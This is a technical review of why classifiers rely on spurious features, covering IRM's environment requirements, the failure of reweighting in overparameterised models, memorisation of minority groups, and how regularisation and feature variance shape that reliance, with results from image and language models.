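Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, reduce the number of environments needed in a different way. The basic model puts the means of the two classes at opposite points, so the negative examples give no further information about the spurious means once the positive ones are known. If the class means can lie anywhere, each class has its own set of averages, and about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough, where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions and k is the number of classes. With 100 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101.

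Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the spurious covariances to vary between environments in a more general, partly random way. They prove that even then, IRM can still use purely spurious features with d_e environments or fewer, and ERM can do worse than chance. Their method needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d_e. It finds the largest subspace in which the covariances match across a small group of environments, then repeats this inside that subspace with a new group. A spurious direction that matches in one group by luck is unlikely to match in the next. Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so 32 of them take about five rounds. In a simulation with 3 core and 32 spurious features, the method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments.

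The threshold therefore applies to IRM and similar methods. Other methods can find the core features in the Gaussian model with fewer environments, but they rely on more of the model's details than IRM does. Chen and colleagues mention a method that needs only a fixed number of environments in their setting, but they reject it as extremely brittle.

### Data on which more environments do not help

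Kamath and colleagues replace the Gaussian features with two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, in imitation of Coloured MNIST. Both bits and the label are +1 or −1. The digit bit disagrees with the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The colour bit disagrees with the label in 20% of examples in one training environment and 25% in the other.

With one spurious feature and two environments, the exact IRM rule works, as the Gaussian theorem would lead one to expect. Its predictor outputs 0.8 or −0.8 depending only on the digit. But IRMv1 approximates a weaker rule, which restricts the classifier to be linear, and under squared loss that rule gives a different predictor. When the digit bit is +1, this predictor outputs 0.96 if the colour agrees and 0.29 if it does not, while ERM outputs 0.94 and 0.45. The weaker rule therefore relies on colour more than ERM does.

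The weaker rule constrains only one number per environment. For squared loss, a zero slope means that the average of f·(f − y) is zero. In the two-bit model, this average is a linear function of how often the colour disagrees with the label. A linear function that is zero at two different disagreement rates is zero at all of them, so adding more environments of this kind rules out no further predictors.

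If the colour disagrees with the label in 90% of test examples, the loss is 0.38 for the weaker rule, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact rule. The shift harms only the predictors' confidence, because all three have the same sign as the digit bit and so are still right 90% of the time.

Finite samples cause another problem, which doesn't appear if we assume unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which the digit disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of examples, and both forms of the rule find a good predictor. They then change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for the colour, as might happen in a sample, and the linear rule leaves only the empty predictor. A penalty of moderate strength can tolerate such differences, but someone has to choose the strength.

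Another departure from the Gaussian model may matter more for photographs. In both models so far, the core features don't fully determine the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features partially informative. They argue that in most datasets labelled by people the core features are fully informative, because the annotator chooses the label by looking at the animal, and the background adds no information about it.

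IRM then has a different problem. Let the core feature be 0 or 1 and equal to the label, and let the spurious feature be 0 or 1 and usually equal to it. A classifier with weight 1 on the core feature, weight 0.9 on the spurious one and a cut-off at 0.95 makes no errors in any environment of this kind. It therefore passes IRM's test for classification error, however many environments there are. It fails only when the spurious feature takes a new value. At −1, for example, a positive example scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and falls below the cut-off. (The core features must not take new values either. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if they can, and if a gap separates the classes in training, no algorithm can guarantee success.)

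As a remedy, Ahuja and colleagues propose an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict well. In the example, a representation of the core feature alone has lower entropy than one that keeps both features. In practice, they penalise the variance of the predictor's output, either alone or together with the IRMv1 penalty.

In their results on the linear unit tests, the Gaussian threshold is a good guide to IRM's performance on the small-margin problem but not on cows and camels, where the core features are fully informative. When they went from three environments to six, which crosses the threshold, IRM's error fell from 48% to 14% on the small-margin problem but went from 45% to 46% on cows and camels. ERM with the bottleneck penalty had an error of 0% to 2% on cows and camels with either number of environments.

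### What happens with trained networks

IRM's best-known success is on Coloured MNIST, where Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% test accuracy with IRMv1, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images. Colour is a single spurious dimension and there are two training environments, so the result is consistent with the linear Gaussian analysis, in which IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions.

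IRMv1's advantage over ERM also depends partly on tuning. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRMv1 settings were chosen to maximise the minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective in training, which a user without test data might pick, did notably worse at test than predicting zero for every image.

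They then changed the label noise and colour rates to match their two-bit counterexample. IRMv1 lost its advantage and performed about as well as ERM, whereas the theory had predicted it would do worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. The failure in the counterexample therefore also occurs in neural networks, but its size depends on how the network mixes the features.

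Ahuja and colleagues tested their distinction on two versions of Coloured MNIST, on photographs from wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) and on a task built from the COCO image collection. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Core features | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, noisy labels | Partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
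| Coloured MNIST, clean labels | Fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | Fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | Fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM helps a lot when the labels are noisy and hardly at all when they are clean, much as the theory predicts. The results on photographs fit the theory less well. IRM was 4.8 points better than ERM on Terra Incognita, where it should have had no advantage, although ERM's results varied by 4.4 points between runs. The second-column entries for Terra Incognita and COCO are also assumptions, since nobody checked whether annotators ever used the background to identify a blurred animal.

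Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) made a broader comparison. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed for running many methods on the same multi-environment image datasets under common rules. According to Kamath and colleagues, ERM with up-to-date networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best specialised methods. Chen and colleagues interpret the results the same way, and add that IRM and its relatives do not consistently beat ERM in a fair evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that the value of λ is often critical, and there is no principled way to choose it without data from the test environment.

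The methods that use covariances have a better record, at least on the benchmarks their inventors chose, but the methods tested on networks were seldom the ones with the guarantee. Chen and colleagues added a row of 28 noise pixels to handwritten digits and let the covariance of the noise differ between 12 environments. Instead of their own algorithm, they tested variants of CORAL, an older method that matches feature distributions across environments while fitting the labels. These variants worked with fewer environments than ERM or IRM needed, and matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last. Their own algorithm learns its features without the labels, which would not produce useful features in a non-linear network.

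Subspace recovery avoids this difficulty by replacing only the trained network's last layer. Wang and colleagues found that ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.4% to 90.1% for networks trained with extra weight on rare groups. Even with environment labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images, it raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks from 62.9% to 73.4%. But on CelebA, ISR-Cov lowered the average accuracy of ERM networks from 95.1% to 90.1%.

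### Does IRM fail for the reason the theorem gives?

Image benchmarks usually have only a few environments, and their backgrounds surely vary in more ways than there are environments. The theorem therefore predicts that IRM will do no better than ERM, which is roughly what the DomainBed comparison found. The result on digits with 28 noise pixels and 12 environments also fits this prediction.

Several other explanations predict the same result. The penalty may be too hard to optimise or tune, as it was even in Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation with six spurious features. The linear form of the rule may admit predictors that the exact rule would exclude. Or the core features may fully determine the labels, in which case IRM's condition does not distinguish between classifiers that are already perfect in training. These explanations lead to different advice. If the threshold is the cause,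 collecting more environments should help, but it would not help with the two-bit data or with cows and camels.

The evidence against the threshold as a general explanation seems fairly strong, because IRM can fail even when the number of environments is above it. There is also only weak evidence that the threshold explains failures on photographs, because nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a photograph has. A better test would use one network and one set of images, add a known number of independent spurious features, such as coloured patches, and vary the number of environments separately. If the theorem correctly explains the failures, each added patch should raise the number of environments IRM needs to beat ERM by about one.

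## Model size and the memorising of exceptions

The Gaussian results so far concern learners with unlimited data, or at least many more examples than weights. Deep networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, even the 56 waterbirds on land. In their 2020 paper on the four-group variant, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on average but less accurate on the worst group. They explained this with a linear model in which a large learner uses the spurious feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions.

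### Why reweighting stops working

The comparison concerns reweighting, a training objective that divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so all four groups have equal influence. Unlike ERM, it requires group labels for the training set.

The linear model keeps the label y and the attribute a of the four-group variant (a = y in the majority groups) and adds noise features, so each example has three kinds of feature:

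core feature: Gaussian with mean y and variance σ²_core

spurious feature: Gaussian with mean a and variance σ²_spu

N noise features: Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise/N each

The noise features carry no information about the label. But if N is much larger than the number of examples, each example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. A linear classifier can use these patterns to fit all the labels, so the data are linearly separable.

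Once the training examples are linearly separable, group weights no longer affect the final classifier. Suppose that weights w classify every training example correctly, and let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) be the margin of example i. Multiplying w by a large number R lowers every loss, and the logistic loss of example i becomes roughly exp(−R·mᵢ). A group weight of c changes this to exp(ln c − R·mᵢ). Even a group weight of 2,000 adds only 7.6 to the exponent, while R keeps growing as training continues. In the limit, only the smallest margin matters, and training converges to the max-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

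### The cost of memorising

The max-margin classifier is also the smallest-norm classifier that separates the training data with unit margin. A classifier memorises an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights. This hardly affects its other predictions, because noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each noise vector has a squared length of about σ²_noise, so raising one example's margin by m adds about m²/σ²_noise to the squared norm of the weights.

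Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority groups, the core feature has variance 1, and the spurious feature has variance 0. The squared weight norms below are in units of 1/σ²_noise. They leave out the weights on the core and spurious features, which add a negligible amount when the noise features are weak.

A classifier that uses only the spurious feature, with a weight of 1, gives all 950 majority examples a margin of 1. The 50 minority examples have a margin of −1, so each needs an extra 2, which adds 4 to a total of 200. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorise far more examples, because noise leaves many of them short of the required margin. Even with the best weight, about 0.67, its total is around 460.

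The separator with the lowest objective value, about 137, uses both features. Its spurious weight is nearly twice its core weight, and it misclassifies about 80% of new minority examples. A reweighted classifier without noise features can't memorise training examples. With enough data, it puts no weight on the spurious feature and misclassifies 16% of each group.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the general version of this comparison. The squared norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of minority examples when the model uses the spurious feature alone, and with the total number of examples when it uses the core feature alone. Using the spurious feature therefore requires a smaller norm if exceptions are rare and the core feature is noisy.

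### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem states that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, if there are enough noise features and the following conditions hold:

- The majority groups make up at least 2000/2001 of the training data.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core variance is at least 1.
- The spurious variance is at most 1/(16 ln(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
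- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600².

The theorem also covers a classifier without noise features, trained with reweighting on unlimited data. If the majority share is exactly 2000/2001, the core variance 1 and the spurious variance 0, its worst-group error is below 1/4. (The exact value is 15.9%, because equal group weights remove the correlation between a and y.)

These conditions are extreme. Together the first two require at least 200,000 majority examples, and the spurious feature's standard deviation can then be at most about 0.06. In Waterbirds the majority outnumbers the minority by only about 19 to 1, compared with 2,000 to 1 in the theorem. The example above suggests that the effect doesn't need such a large imbalance, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Nor does the theorem give a usable value for how many noise features are enough.

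The theorem compares small and large models only under reweighting. Its lower bound for large models also applies to ERM, since both objectives lead to the same classifier. But small ERM models also do poorly on the minority. In the 1,000-example case, ERM without noise features would misclassify about 68% of it, given enough data from the same distribution.

### Experiments on images and synthetic data

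For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ten-layer convolutional networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used random features, which are easier to analyse than a trained network. They took the output of a fixed, pretrained network, multiplied it by a random matrix, set negative values to zero, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The model's size is the number of rows in the matrix, up to 10,000.

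They also used random features on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example had 100 core features with variance 100 and 100 spurious features with variance 1. All the models in the table used reweighting.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | Over 60% |
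| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as model size increased in all three cases. The large models also fitted the minority groups perfectly in training, so they had learned those examples in a way that did not transfer to new ones.

The synthetic data allow a more direct test of the memorisation account. A large model gave the best worst-group result when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise, and also when they made the majority and minority groups equal in size. Increasing model size also did more harm as the spurious features became less noisy relative to the core features. All three results agree with the account, at a majority share of only 90%.

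The evidence from photographs is less direct because researchers cannot control how noisy a bird's core features are. Sagawa and colleagues note that the core feature might be accurate but complicated, so using it would require large weights. In that case, increasing model size could hurt performance for a reason other than noise in the core feature.

### Throwing data away

The analysis led to the odd recommendation to delete most of the majority examples. Reweighting keeps all of them, and a classifier that relies on the core feature still has to memorise many. Subsampling removes majority examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In the 1,000-example case, this leaves 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The spurious feature no longer helps, so the penalty for memorising everything is 100, compared with about 46 for relying on the core feature. The minority error falls back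 to about 16%.

On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. After subsampling, larger models also did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and the synthetic data.

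This supports the theory more strongly than the original curves do. The model was built to explain why larger models do worse, but it also predicted that removing data would help where reweighting had failed, even though the two are usually treated as near substitutes. Strong regularisation also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, though it reduced their average accuracy somewhat.

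### When the core feature is enough

In this model the core feature is noisy, so even a classifier that ignores the background has to memorise some training examples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead study core features that are fully informative about the label. They also assume that the core features have the same distribution in every environment. Finally, they assume that the spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core features given the label.

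It is not obvious that training should fail here. Let the core feature equal y, and the spurious feature equal y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. The dataset then has four distinct points, the corners of a square, so the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature, however rare the exceptions are.

Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why real data differ from the square, the first of which they call a geometric skew. In random features of handwritten digits, the norm needed to separate the classes grows with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult ones. Separating only the few minority examples with core features therefore takes a much smaller norm than separating the whole dataset. A classifier can keep its norm small by using the spurious feature for the majority and only enough of the core features to correct the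 minority.

Let r be the norm needed to separate the minority examples with core features, divided by the norm needed for all examples. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, the simplified form of their theorem bounds its weight in the max-margin classifier:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The lower bound is negative above r = 0.25, so it no longer guarantees any reliance on the spurious feature.

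The second reason, a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. On the square, with exponential loss and very small steps, the weights after time t have an exact solution, where p is the majority share:

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.95, the spurious weight is 37% of the core weight at t = 100, 18% at t = 10,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. Training never reduces the spurious weight, which rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47, but the core weight slowly outgrows it. Because the core weight is always larger, reversing the spurious feature causes no errors on the square. Errors occur only if the reversed feature is also larger at test than in training. At t = 10,000, for example, it must be more than 5.7 times its training size.

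Oversampling the minority removes a statistical skew, as Nagarajan and colleagues note, but not a geometric one, because repeating a point does not move it. This fits the failure of reweighting in large models.

### Testing the skews on networks

To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset from 30,000 images of digits. Each image appeared twice, once with each value of an added spurious channel, so the channel was uncorrelated with the label. They then copied majority examples until these outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1, which changed the frequencies but not the geometry. A fully connected network trained on the duplicated data was less robust to changes in the spurious channel than one trained on the control data. A residual network (a standard image network) showed the same effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with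 coloured lines as the spurious feature.

This is a well-designed test because the duplicated data contain no new images. However, the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control data was not completely robust either, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

The evidence for geometric skews in networks is weaker. Networks have no single agreed measure of margin, so the measure used was how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted the data. This distance generally grew with the number of examples, but for one CIFAR-10 network it levelled off when the learning rate fell during training and grew when the rate was fixed.

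They also coloured photographs of cats and dogs independently of the label, making nearly all of them bluish and about 20 out of 18,000 greenish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy dropped by more than 20%. They argue that the difference between the two colour channels contains a scaled copy of the picture, which predicts the label with one sign in bluish images and the opposite sign in greenish ones. This explanation is plausible, but the drop alone does not establish it.

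The clearest example of a geometric skew on real data comes from Nagarajan and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from personal records. They selected 581 training examples in which use of public transport matched the label and 10 in which it did not. Test accuracy was 99.5% on examples where the two matched and 57.2% on those where they did not. On the original data, which lacked this correlation, the same kind of classifier made no test errors.

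### Larger networks trained without group weights

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models did not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improved it, which appears to contradict the earlier findings. They tested several families of image networks and the language model BERT. On Waterbirds, a pretrained residual network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. But their experiments used a different objective and different starting weights from the earlier ones.

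| | Sagawa and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Reweighted, so each group counts equally | ERM, with no group weights |
| Starting weights, CelebA | Random | Pretrained or random |
| Starting weights, Waterbirds | Fixed pretrained features, with only a classifier trained on top | Pretrained or random, with the whole network trained |
| Effect of size on worst-group error | Rises | Falls or stays level |

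The change of objective explains most of the contradiction. Under ERM, small models already rely on the spurious feature, so there is little good performance to lose by making them larger. Sagawa and colleagues had reported this, with ERM errors on the worst group above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size. When Pham and colleagues repeated those width experiments with ERM, large models again had worst-group errors near 50% on both datasets.

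Whether larger networks did better depended largely on their starting weights. Networks trained from random weights did not improve with size, whereas pretrained ones did on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, though not on CelebA. In the theorem, a larger model has more noise features but the same core feature. A larger pretrained network may also have a better feature for the bird, which amounts to a lower core variance. The theorem does not cover that change, so the pretrained results do not contradict it, but they do limit its use to practitioners, who mostly start from pretrained networks and often have no group labels.

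### Pretrained networks with balanced classes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair test in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* because they combine pretrained networks with reweighting. They balanced the classes (landbirds against waterbirds, for example) rather than the groups, and trained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters for much longer than usual.

Giving the rarer class more weight, or sampling it more often, at first improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. Accuracy on the worst group then collapsed as training continued, often to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the small group within the rarer class. The max-margin argument also predicts the collapse, since weights should matter early in training but have no effect once the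 network fits all the training data.

Removing data worked well on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so cutting landbirds to match the number of waterbirds also discarded most of the landbirds on water, which were already rare. Subsampling by group would have kept them. Removing only some landbirds and sampling waterbirds more often reached 81.1% on Waterbirds.

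With a suitable form of balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12% among models that fitted all the training data. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues also reran the residual-network experiments of Pham and colleagues. They found that balancing made size more helpful on Waterbirds, while on CelebA it raised accuracy at every size without changing how accuracy varied with size.

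The claim that larger models rely more on spurious features is false as a general rule for pretrained networks. The narrower prediction, that weighting training examples loses its effect when a model fits all of them, has held up better.

### Do trained networks memorise the minority?

These results concern accuracy, and a network could produce them without memorising anything. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a 50-layer residual network trained by ERM on Waterbirds. They zeroed the channels with the largest loss gradient for a group and measured the change in that group's training accuracy. Zeroing up to three channels changed it by as much as 11.96% for minority groups but by at most 2.15% for majority groups.

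Closeness to the decision boundary may explain part of this difference. The network correctly classified only 47.83% of the landbirds on water in training, so many of those images were probably near the boundary, where a small disturbance can change the answer. But You and colleagues also found that minority accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable when they altered the same channels. That is hard to explain by closeness to the boundary and suggests that the channels store something about particular training images. Still, the network misclassified about half of this group in training, so it is not the perfect memoriser described in the theorem.

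Another approach is to discourage memorising and see whether the worst group benefits. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that memorising the exceptions brings the training loss to zero, which leaves no training signal for learning a better feature. Their method uses predictions on held-out examples to detect memorising and adjusts the network's outputs accordingly. *FairDropout* (2025) restricts memorising with a form of dropout (switching off units during training) tied to individual examples. It reports higher worst-group accuracy on image, X-ray and language tasks without using group labels. These gains are consistent with the memorisation account but don't prove it, because other ways of restraining a network can also help the worst group.

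### Language models up to 405 billion parameters

Tests on much larger models are less tidy, since nobody can list all the groups in a language model's training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. These contained accidental correlations. For instance, prompts in Malay or Indonesian tended to have short answers. They tested for three such correlations by adding the triggering feature to new prompts. Models of all three sizes had learned them, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

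This is evidence against the hope that size alone removes spurious correlations. It neither confirms nor refutes the theorem, which concerns a reweighted objective and classifiers that fit every label.

Changing the data had a clearer effect. The fine-tuning set included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and answers that rejected the premise. The resulting model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues removed the false-premise examples, or added similar questions with true premises, the model rejected fewer true claims.

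However, rebalancing can also reduce accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images chosen because they contain spurious correlations. As the share of such images rose, accuracy improved on kinds of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary images.

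## Why large-variance features are preferred

In the previous section, which features the smallest-norm classifier used depended on how noisy they were and how many exceptions they left. The scale of a feature matters too. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature by 1,000 without changing how well it predicts the label, and the best predictor divides the weight by 1,000 to compensate. But a learner that favours small weights will now rely on the feature much more, because a tiny weight on it has a large effect. If spurious features tend to have a larger scale than core features, such a learner will rely on them too much.

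### Simplicity as variance

Researchers often describe this preference as a bias towards simple features, but they define "simple" in different ways. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, mention several definitions, including the complexity of the smallest network that can learn the feature, the number of linear pieces needed to separate the classes, and the feature's size and position in an image. Their own definition uses only the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. They call a feature simple if it lies along directions with large eigenvalues.

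A feature can be simple by one definition and not by another. For example, a faint watermark in one corner of a photograph is easy for a small network to detect but adds almost nothing to the variance of the pixels. Holstege and colleagues extend the covariance definition to classifiers by measuring the simplicity of a linear classifier as wᵀΣw/wᵀw, the variance of its score divided by the squared norm of its weights.

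The preference for large eigenvalues follows from a change of coordinates. Let w_k be the weight along the k-th eigenvector, and λ_k the variance in that direction. Dividing each direction by its standard deviation gives every direction a variance of 1, which is called whitening. To leave the score unchanged, the weight has to become v_k = √λ_k · w_k. The squared norm of the original weights is then

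‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k

Here v_k measures how much direction k contributes to the score. The same contribution adds one hundredth as much to the squared norm if the variance is 100 as it does if the variance is 1. The max-margin classifier minimises this squared norm, and a weight penalty adds a multiple of it to the loss.

The label does not appear in the sum, so core and spurious directions with the same variance are favoured equally. This preference does harm only if the spurious features have more of the variance than the core features. Bombari and Mondelli consider this likely for image backgrounds, because background pixels behave consistently across images, which concentrates most of their variance in a few directions.

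### How regularisation can add reliance

Bombari and Mondelli study ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². Their target is a linear function of the core features plus noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but give no further information about the target. This problem is easier than the worked example in the first section because the best predictor for the training distribution is also the invariant predictor.

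Their measure of reliance, C, is calculated by swapping objects between photographs. In a photograph of a boat on a blue background, for example, they replace the boat with an object from a randomly chosen photograph, keep the background, and record the model's prediction. C is the covariance between this prediction and the target of the original photograph. It is zero if the model ignores the background.

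For Gaussian data with many features and a similar number of examples, they prove that C is close to

C = θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ

where θ contains the true weights, which are zero on the spurious features, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ is the effective regularisation, which solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)

for n training examples. With unlimited data τ equals λ, and with fewer examples it is larger.

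In the smallest case, one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is α, and the target is the core feature plus noise. The formula becomes

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

This is zero without regularisation and peaks at τ = √(1 − α²). The table gives the values for α = 0.8 and the weights that produce them.

| τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Spurious weight / core weight |
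|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Regularisation spreads the weight over both features because two moderate weights have a smaller squared norm than one large weight. Above τ = 0.6, C falls again, but only because all predictions shrink towards zero. The ratio in the last column keeps rising towards 0.8. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction of its weights, so the fall in C is misleading for classification.

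In the example, C also increases with the spurious feature's variance. At τ = 0.6, with the correlation between the spurious and core features held at 0.8, C is 0.08 when the variance is 0.25, 0.20 when it is 1, and 0.32 when it is 4.

Regularisation helps by making the model less sensitive to label noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when there are more examples than features, a little regularisation lowers the test loss on the training distribution. They also prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and there are enough examples per feature, the λ with the lowest test loss lies where C is positive and still rising. Anyone who tunes λ on validation data from the training distribution will therefore tend to choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features.

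### Checks on coloured digits and photographs

The first check used a version of Coloured MNIST with only zeros and ones, in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. Linear regression on the pixels reproduced the shape of the theoretical curve. C was near zero for very small λ, peaked at about λ = 10, and then fell. Around λ = 0.1, the test loss was falling while C was rising, as the trade-off predicts.

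Bombari and Mondelli used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, and treated the central 22 by 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the background. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the border, which spreads its variance more evenly over directions. C fell as the largest eigenvalue's share of the border's variance fell. This agrees with the theory, but adding noise also makes the background less informative about the object, so the experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of a weaker correlation.

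On both datasets, the curves for a network with two trained layers resembled those of linear regression at large λ, but C stayed well above zero even with almost no regularisation. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli analyse a wide version of the random features model from the previous section. They prove that, even at λ = 0, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on how non-linear the units are. In a simulation on Gaussian data, a common activation function (tanh) gave a penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive C, while a nearly linear one gave a penalty of about 0.005 and a C close to zero.

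The comparison is a good test of the mechanism because only the activation function changed. But a random first layer does not learn features, so it only partly models the network it is meant to explain.

### Opposite advice about regularisation

The ridge model suggests that regularisation can increase reliance on spurious features. But in the previous section's four-group model, stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. Adjusting the penalty based on only one of these analyses would therefore move it in the wrong direction for the other.

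Most of the conflict comes from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues had already found the same pattern in deep networks when they compared ERM with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also tried strong penalties on models trained by ERM, and worst-group error stayed the same or got worse. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

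| Dataset | Objective | Standard penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | ERM | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% |

With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training example. ERM then fits the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7%. Group DRO fits those groups better but has somewhat lower average accuracy.

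In the two-feature example, the penalty's effect depends on the objective. With equal group weights, α is 0, so C is zero for every τ and the penalty adds no reliance on the spurious feature. Under ERM, the correlation remains, and the penalty spreads weight onto that feature.

The models also behave differently without a penalty. The ridge example has more data points than weights, so squared loss has a single solution, which recovers the true weights apart from noise. In the overparameterised four-group model, training with λ set to zero still leads to the max-margin classifier, so the preference for large-variance directions remains. A strong penalty stops this model from fitting every example, so the group weights matter again.

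The spurious feature adds information about the label in the four-group model, but in the ridge model it adds none once the core features are known.

The two analyses therefore roughly agree about ERM, but the evidence from networks is less consistent. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that changing the learning rate and weight penalty changed ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best run, at 72.8%, used larger values of both than the run they compared it with. They also chose when to stop training by worst-group validation accuracy, so the penalty may not be what improved the result. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy. The advice to regularise strongly is best supported for image networks trained with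 group labels.

### Whitening before a linear probe

If unequal variances cause the preference, making them equal should remove it. In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues proposed whitening the features before fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted on the fixed internal features of a trained network. The norm penalty then becomes Σ v_k², which weights every direction equally. The method needs neither group labels nor knowledge of which features are spurious.

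Standardising is more common than whitening, but it scales each coordinate to variance 1 separately and leaves the correlations between them unchanged. A hundred perfectly correlated coordinates with variance 1 still form a single direction with variance 100.

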